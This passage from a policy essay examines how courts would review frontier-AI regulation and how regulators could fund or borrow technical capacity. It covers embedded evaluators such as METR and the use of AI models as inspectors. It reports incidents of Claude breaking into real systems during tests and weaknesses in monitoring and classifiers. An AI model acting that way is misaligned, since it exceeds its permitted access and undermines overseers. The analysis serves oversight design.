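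The Supreme Court has also limited how agencies can impose fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that the SEC could not use its own in-house judges to fine an investment manager for fraud, because the Constitution guaranteed the manager a jury trial. Companies then tried the argument against many other agencies, but by November 2025 federal courts had ruled against the challengers in 34 of 38 decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Agencies Avoid Disaster After High Court’s In-House Judge Ruling* (2025).

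An American AI agency probably could not fine a developer for lying about a test result without going to court, because that closely resembles fraud. A fine for skipping a required test might survive, because in 1977 the Supreme Court allowed an agency to impose penalties for unsafe workplaces, and Jarkesy did not overrule that decision.

When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, although the Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices upheld a scheme under which the Federal Communications Commission charges telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet service. The majority accepted that a private company calculates the charges because the commission keeps the final say. An AI agency that relied on private auditors would also have to keep the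 final say.

*Corner Post* (2024) made old rules easier to challenge in court. A truck stop that opened in North Dakota in 2018 wanted to challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees, but the usual time limit for suing the government is six years. The Supreme Court decided that the six years start when a rule first harms the party suing. If an AI agency issued a rule in 2028, a company founded in 2036 could still challenge it, unless Congress had set a shorter deadline.

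### A lawsuit over a new kind of model

Suppose Congress passes a short law telling an agency to "establish tests for models posing a severe risk" and requiring developers to pass those tests before release. The agency first applies the law to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Two years later a company announces a much smaller model. One copy can complete only 2 of the agency's 20 hardest hacking tasks, but 500 copies that share the work and check one another complete 13. The company plans to sell the 500 copies as a package.

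The agency invites comments and issues a new rule. Under the rule, a model now poses a severe risk if it can complete ten of the tasks in any arrangement the developer sells. The company sues, arguing that the law Congress wrote covers dangerous models but not harmless models in dangerous arrangements.

Under Chevron, the judge would first have asked whether Congress had settled the matter. The word "model" could mean one copy or the product that customers use, and nothing else in this short law settles which. The judge would then have asked whether the agency's reading was reasonable. The agency's engineers would have explained that customers rarely run one copy alone, and that testing a single copy would miss the abilities they pay for. The agency would almost certainly have won this point, even if the judge thought that "model" more naturally meant one copy.

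Today the judge has to pick the best reading of the statute. The company's lawyers will argue that "severe" is clear, because judges who find a statute clear usually rule against the agency. The agency's lawyers will argue that Congress gave it discretion. That argument is only partly convincing, since the law lets the agency establish tests but does not specify who decides which models must take them. A sympathetic judge might still find that discretion in "severe", which is a flexible word like "appropriate".

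If neither argument succeeds, the judge weighs the two readings. The engineers' explanation still counts under Skidmore, but its weight depends partly on consistency, which hurts the agency here because it began with a rule about training operations. This is awkward for AI regulation, where a good regulator has to change its approach often. Goodwin and Holm found a few cases in which judges used the Skidmore factors against an agency, for instance because it had departed from its past practice. The agency in this example has roughly an even chance of winning.

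The rest of the lawsuit would run much as it did before 2024. The company may dispute the agency's finding that 500 copies complete 13 tasks. The judge will then decide whether the evidence supports that finding, without running a new test. An agency that repeated the experiment many times, kept full records and looked into the company's conflicting results should win. If the agency had no engineers of its own and copied the number from an outside report, it might not be able to explain why the company's experiment gave a different answer.

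The company may also challenge the threshold of ten tasks. The agency has to explain why it didn't choose eight or fifteen and answer any serious comment proposing another figure, but it needn't prove that ten is the perfect number. It could defend its choice by showing, for example, that models which complete ten tasks can usually break into a typical hospital network without human help. To make that argument, it would need people who understand both the models and the networks.

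### Redrafting the statute

Congress could avoid most of this trouble by writing a longer law. The clauses below are one way to do it.

| Clause | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A "covered model" is one that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties or major damage to essential services, as the agency defines by regulation. | Gives the agency open power to define the term, as the nuclear safety law does. |
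| The agency shall assess a model together with the tools, computing power and number of copies that users are likely to have. | Settles the dispute in the example. |
| The agency may delay or forbid the release of a covered model that fails its tests. | Supplies the clear permission that the major questions doctrine demands. |
| In setting tests, the agency shall weigh the likelihood and scale of harm, the benefits of the model and the cost of testing. | Gives the agency an intelligible principle. |
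| The agency shall review its definition and tests every year and change them as technology changes. | Makes a change of approach part of the job, so that it looks less like inconsistency. |
| Anyone who challenges a regulation must do so within 60 days. | Overrides the longer period available under *Corner Post*. |
| The agency shall ask a federal court to impose any fine. | Avoids a dispute over jury trials. |

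With this law in force, the company in the example could no longer win by citing a dictionary definition. It could argue that its package would not substantially help anyone cause mass casualties or major damage, but that is mainly a dispute about evidence, in which the agency's experts have the advantage. The judge would still check that the agency had stayed within the law's definition. If the agency tried to cover a model because it produced offensive jokes, the agency would lose, however much discretion it had on other questions.

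Drafting can't remove every risk, because a developer might still argue that software and its outputs are speech, and that a ban on release is the kind of advance censorship the First Amendment almost always forbids. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the agency a short deadline, making it prove the danger and guaranteeing a quick hearing in court. But Congress would have to agree on all these clauses, which is much harder than agreeing on a vague one.

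### Does the change cripple AI rulemaking?

People who think the loss of Chevron deference makes AI harder to regulate point to the speed of the technology. Congress rarely passes major laws, and AI developers can change how they build models several times while a bill awaits a vote. Under Chevron, an agency could stretch an unclear phrase to cover something new and expect a judge to accept it. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. These models are a particularly hard case because an agency would need the power to stop their publication, which the major questions doctrine and the First Amendment both make difficult to claim.

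The opposite view is that the change matters little, because no federal statute yet gives an agency the power to make developers submit frontier models for testing or to block their release. Judges therefore have no agency reading of such a statute to reject. Loper Bright also interprets a federal law about federal agencies, so it does not bind state judges who review how California and New York apply their own AI laws. Some state courts had refused to adopt Chevron long before the Supreme Court abandoned it.

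This second view is right about the present, but it is less reassuring about what happens when officials try to apply older statutes to AI, as they are likely to do while Congress hesitates. A judge looking for the best reading of a 1970s law is unlikely to decide that it covers frontier models unless its wording is very broad.

The loss of deference also hampers officials who want weaker rules. According to *Trump bets Chevron's fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife* (Stevenson, 2026), the Trump administration is relying on Chevron's fall to rewrite protections for endangered wildlife, and that effort will fail if judges read the law differently. Similarly, an administration friendly to AI companies could not count on judges to defer if it read a strict safety law as exempting most of those companies.

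*Loper Bright* would probably not seriously weaken an AI regulator that had a well-written statute. Persuading Congress to write one is the bigger problem. Legislators now have to grant broad powers explicitly, and *Trump v. Slaughter* has given those who distrust a president another reason not to grant them.

### Export controls escape most of these limits

The order that took Anthropic's two most capable models off the market in June 2026 was an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department, not a rule of this kind. Such a letter privately tells one exporter that it now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that it takes effect at once and that the department does not have to invite comments first. Officials had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic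 “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part on judicial review. A company therefore can't ask a judge to strike down an export-control order as arbitrary, and the provision on which Loper Bright rests, which tells courts to decide all questions of law, does not apply. The company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or went entirely beyond their powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second claim to a Hail Mary pass, a last-ditch attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

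The standard of review matters here because the government's reading of its own regulations was weak. Those regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable users see only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its control. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few named countries, but it covered foreigners from every country.

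The government could have replied that competitors can copy part of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, so giving them access is a little like handing over the technology. Rozenshtein adds that some answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered it. Under the best-reading test, the government would probably have failed to show that using a model is an export. Where a company must instead show that officials plainly exceeded their powers, the government may be able to win with a strained but arguable reading.

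No judge has ruled on the point. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, asked a court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case after the government restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm. When an agency withdraws an order within weeks, courts may never decide whether it was legal.

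The major questions doctrine might not have helped Legion either. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy, where Congress usually means to give the president flexibility.

The remaining checks were political and commercial. Within a week, members of the House questioned the order in a letter to the Commerce Department, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

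Courts can sometimes review decisions that the government justifies on national security grounds. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under a procurement law that allows a direct challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington, and Anthropic used that right in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). MLex's *US judges back Anthropic in challenge to risk designation* (2026) reports that 149 former judges argued in a separate filing that officials who invoke national security must still follow the ordinary rules of interpretation and review. Congress could have written a similar right of challenge into the export-control law.

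Officials who write a public testing rule must collect and answer comments, then defend the rule in court, perhaps for years, whereas they can send one company a private letter in an afternoon and face almost no review. Voluntary testing agreements are also hard to challenge, because a company that can formally refuse has no legal order to take to a judge. Strict court review may therefore lead the government to rely less on published standards and more on informal pressure, which requires less technical evidence.

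### European courts

A developer that the European Commission fines under the AI Act can sue in the EU's General Court, then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. These courts never had an equivalent of Chevron. Their judges decide what EU legislation means, as American judges now do, but they review complex scientific and economic assessments lightly, looking for a "manifest error" rather than replacing the Commission's view with their own. In 2002, for instance, the General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's scientific advisers had seen no immediate risk.

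Since a merger case in 2005, EU judges have checked, even under light review, that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and that it can support the Commission's conclusion. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for giving computer makers rebates that shut out a rival. The General Court applied this scrutiny, found errors in the Commission's economic test and annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2024. A company fined over a frontier model could ask for the same scrutiny of the hacking or biology tests in its case.

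The AI Act lets European judges cancel, reduce or increase a fine even if the Commission made no mistake. After losing the first case against Intel, the Commission fined the company €376 million for part of the same conduct, and in December 2025 the General Court cut that to about €237 million. The American company in the earlier example might face a jury, while in Europe the Commission sets the fine first and judges can change it afterwards.

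In 1991 the European Court of Justice annulled a customs decision about an electron microscope, partly because the experts who advised on it lacked the scientific knowledge to judge the instrument and had not consulted anyone who had it. The Technical University of Munich had imported the microscope from Japan in the 1980s, and the European Commission, on the experts' advice, had refused to exempt it from customs duty. The court reasoned that when judges leave an authority room for technical judgement, the authority must examine the case carefully and give adequate reasons. A developer could use this ruling against the EU AI Office if lawyers and policy officers had assessed the developer's model without enough help from people who understood it.

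## Can the missing capacity be funded, borrowed or automated?

A government with too few experts to check a frontier model can hire more, use specialists who work for someone else, or give part of the work to AI models. Each option should help a regulator check a company's claims, find what the company left out, defend decisions in court and repeat this work for the next model.

### What a fully staffed centre would cost

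The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged CAISSI (then called CAISI) would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a small, very secure computing cluster. Some tests need a copy of a model's weights, and foreign spies would try to steal any copy the government held, so the most sensitive machines would have no outside connection.

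The cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 16,000 for training Meta's Llama 3.1. At an assumed $40,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $20 million, so most of the set-up money would go elsewhere, presumably to the building and its defences. If Congress spread the set-up cost over the five-year authorisation the memo recommends, the whole plan would cost between $98 million and $210 million a year.

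The Institute for Progress, a science and technology policy think tank, gives lower figures, partly because its budget has no separate item for a secure facility. It estimates that a "limited" centre running basic tests on new models would need $26 million a year, and that a centre able to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million.

In this estimate, each technical post costs about $350,000, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and administration. The institute adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for contractors and 8% for computing. The table applies the same proportions to other budgets. Its last column assumes that a thorough test of one model costs $600,000, as in the earlier example.

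| Yearly budget | Source of the figure | Staff | Computing | Models tested thoroughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Current appropriation | 22 | $0.7 million | 1 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | 44 | $1.4 million | 2 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 | $1.8 million | 3 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress | 184 | $5.7 million | 9 |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | 219 | $6.8 million | 11 |

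The computing budgets look too small. Anthropic and OpenAI released five models in September 2026 alone, and testing them all this thoroughly would cost $3 million, more than half of the annual computing allowance in the $84 million budget. Free credits from the developers could make up the difference, but the agency would then depend on the companies it was testing.

If CAISI matched the industry median salary of more than $500,000 that Salvador and colleagues report, and its other costs per post stayed the same, $84 million would pay for about 100 people instead of 184.

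### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for CAISSI. They had not introduced it by July 2026, when Transformer reported that a provision overriding state AI laws had left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress. Lawmakers then tried to put more of that money into the narrower AI Security and Innovation Act, but a House rule stopped them from authorising more for CAISSI than the $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

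The president requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which is more than that ceiling. Even if one of the bills passes, it will only permit the spending, and Congress will have to appropriate the money separately.

The administration could fund an $84 million centre without a new law. The Institute for Progress notes that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of the agency's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion. The centre would take about 11% of that flexible money, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories.

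With this budget, CAISSI could repeat developers' main tests and would have engineers to answer a company's experts in court. But it would still struggle to find what a company had left out, because even 184 people cannot inspect an internal model without the developer's permission. And if Congress cut the budget two years later, the centre would lose the staff it had just trained.

### Charging the developers

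A yearly fee on developers could protect an AI regulator from some of these swings, as fees on banks do for bank supervisors. Developers could easily afford it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of Anthropic's recent actions, which includes deals for $500 billion in computing. An $84 million levy on Anthropic alone would be less than 0.02% of that amount.

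Deciding what to charge for is harder. A fee for each model submitted would give companies a reason to submit fewer, which is a serious flaw while testing is voluntary. A fee based on profit would raise nothing from a developer that was losing money. The EU's supervisory fee for large online platforms has this problem because it is capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. A fee based on computing spending would more closely match the scale of a developer's work, but the agency would need someone who could audit the figure.

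Because there are few developers, a regulator funded by their fees would also depend heavily on each one. If five companies paid equal shares, each would supply 20% of the regulator's income, more than Washington Mutual supplied to its lenient supervisor before the financial crisis. Congress could reduce this dependence by making the fee compulsory and fixing the total in law, so that if one company left, the others would cover its share and the regulator's budget wouldn't fall.

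Donations would be a poor substitute. The EPIC Act, a bill in Congress, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. Their donations could pay for fellowships, but a developer that disliked a finding could stop giving.

### Licensed private verifiers

Private organisations can raise money faster than CAISI can. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, around seven times CAISI's yearly appropriation. Several proposals would therefore leave most experts in private bodies supervised by the government.

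The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a system they call regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm, and license private regulators whose methods can achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods than a single agency would, while officials concentrate on whether the regulators meet the targets.

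In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that developers could choose to be overseen by a private body. In return, they would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and he would license several private bodies so that different approaches could compete. These bodies would oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because developers now update their models almost weekly and a rule about a particular model soon goes out of date.

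The Great American AI Act would put a weaker version into law. Frontier developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by CAISSI, but they wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

Private auditors would have a conflict of interest because developers would choose and pay them. An auditor that reports a serious fault may lose the client to a more lenient competitor, which would be a large loss for a private body that depends on three or four clients.

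An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that this problem is real and that regulators can reduce it. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan and the state regulator changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

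An AI agency could copy this system by assigning verifiers and paying them from a levy on developers. It would still need its own testers to recheck a sample of the results, so private verifiers would reduce the number of government experts needed but not replace them entirely. Pollution auditors measure known substances with standard instruments, but AI evaluations are less standardized. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned that inconsistent methods make them hard to compare. If five licensed bodies each invent their own tests, officials may not be able to tell whether a model did well because it is safer or because its test was easier.

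### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have begun to give outside evaluators access without waiting for a law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a team from METR had started on those terms. The team's six members use company equipment and have similar access to Anthropic's own risk assessors.

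The company also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Under its criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | Who controls publication |
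|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Much the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto, but can redact set categories of information and decides what belongs in them |
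| Four groups at OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its permission at any time. Gyges adds that an accountant with ties as close as some of METR's would have to decline the audit.

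METR's later reports partly address the concern about independence, since they contain conclusions that Anthropic would not have chosen to publish, but evaluators still need the company's permission to be there. Anthropic plans to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, by 15 December. The most useful support would be a legal right to stay, so that a company could not remove an evaluator for a finding it disliked.

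### What METR could establish

METR had less access for its October review than the embedded team now has. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. They assessed whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended.

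The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

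By reading a private document, the reviewers could find weaknesses in the argument and evidence that the public had not seen, but they could not establish that the models had no dangerous aims. Their reassurance is also temporary, because the argument that a model is too weak to do much harm has to be made again for each stronger model.

METR had much better access for its November study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. At CAISSI's cost of $350,000 a post, that work would cost less than $200,000. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models.

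METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that someone who saw only public models could still argue that the pace had not changed.

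Access also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the figure just below two and called it plausible that the company had already passed that level. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea how close the company was to a threshold in its own safety policy.

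In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. A small outside group can therefore check claims and find undisclosed facts, which are the first two things a regulator must be able to do.

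Defending a decision in court would be harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on hidden evidence. That is enough for a reader who trusts METR, but a judge would want the evidence, and an agency could supply it under seal only if it had obtained it too. Legislators who want to use embedded evaluators should therefore give the regulator a right to the unredacted report.

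Even full access left METR and Anthropic's researchers unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. When METR included models from every developer in its main benchmark analysis, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

### Using AI models as inspectors

AI models can already do much of the reading. In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test, for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The agent found three. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

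Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing comparable. At five minutes per flagged transcript, a person would need about 380 years of full-time work. No agency could do this by hand, so any agency that wants to know what happened during a company's internal tests will need a model to help. But an earlier automated search had missed the fourth incident, and a request from outsiders led to its discovery.

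Models could also help with ordinary testing. The Institute for Progress points out that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, guessed until something worked, or failed because the question was faulty. A model can sort these records and pass the doubtful ones to a person, which would save a small agency a great deal of time.

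Automating oversight is difficult because the best models belong to the companies under inspection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's own assessment of misalignment risk. This review may catch mistakes, but Anthropic trained Claude, and the assessment is partly about Claude. A regulator that used Claude to inspect Anthropic would have the same problem. A model may overlook faults that it shares with its successor, even if nobody intended that, and the company might be able to read the regulator's questions.

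An agency could use a rival developer's model instead, or run an open-weight model on its own computers and accept that the model will be some months behind the most advanced ones. It could also hide 50 known faults in a set of records and count how many the model finds.

Comparing two models' findings gives a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. Suppose one model finds 40 problems in a company's file and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The second model found 60% of the first one's 40. If it finds 60% of all problems, its 30 findings imply about 50 problems. Together the models found 46, so they missed about four. This works only if the models make independent mistakes. Models trained on similar data probably overlook many of the same problems, so the true number missed would be higher.

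Automated checks can also fail for a long time before anyone notices. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admitted that a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

Models can also do some research. The Institute for Progress describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. The institute also sees signs that models are quickly getting better at deciding which experiments are worth trying, but it finds the evidence for this less clear than for writing software.

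A regulator needs similar judgement. An official reviewing a developer's file has to notice the missing test that would change the conclusion, and success at that is harder to measure than success in an experiment.

For now, it would be sensible to have models search records, repeat established tests and draft new ones, while people decide what to look for and which results matter. This could let 40 officials check as many claims as a much larger staff could without AI. The officials would still need to understand a decision to defend it, because a company's lawyers will question them and not the model.

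### Tests go out of date faster than budgets pass

Any added capacity has to keep up with the models. The Institute for Progress reports that the length of software task that AI can complete is doubling roughly every seven months. Suppose that in December 2026 CAISSI's managers decide they need 20 more engineers to build harder tests. If the president's next budget request includes them and Congress passes it on time, the money arrives in October 2027. Hiring takes another three to six months, so the engineers start work about 14 months after the decision. By then, at the seven-month rate, models can complete tasks four times as long. If the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic also halved the doubling time, the tasks would be 16 times as long.

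CAISI's $27 million budget request was out of date before Congress could vote on it. The administration prepared the request before Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which could carry out large cyberattacks with far less human help than earlier models.

The Institute for Progress makes a similar mistake by assuming that tests can run for many years before they need major changes, which would let CAISI hire most of its engineers early and move them to other work later. But UK AISI's hour-long software tasks became too easy within about two years. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have also stopped distinguishing between its models. An agency that has to keep replacing its tests needs most of its test-builders permanently, so the institute's $84 million estimate is probably too low for the work it describes.

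Secure computing takes even longer to set up. The Federation of American Scientists' plan would begin building the protected facility 12 to 18 months in, and its goal was full capacity by early 2027. CAISI cannot meet that date while its teams aren't hiring.

Outside evaluators and AI models can start work sooner than new public staff. METR completed its November assessment in less than three months, and an agency can switch to a better model on the day it comes out. Congress could shorten the delay for public staff by giving the agency multiyear funding and a reserve it may spend when a new model makes its tests obsolete. A levy tied to developers' spending on computing would grow with the industry without a new vote. Hiring would then be the main delay, and an agency could shorten it by keeping a list of cleared candidates and recruiting people who can build new kinds of tests rather than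 specialists in its existing ones.
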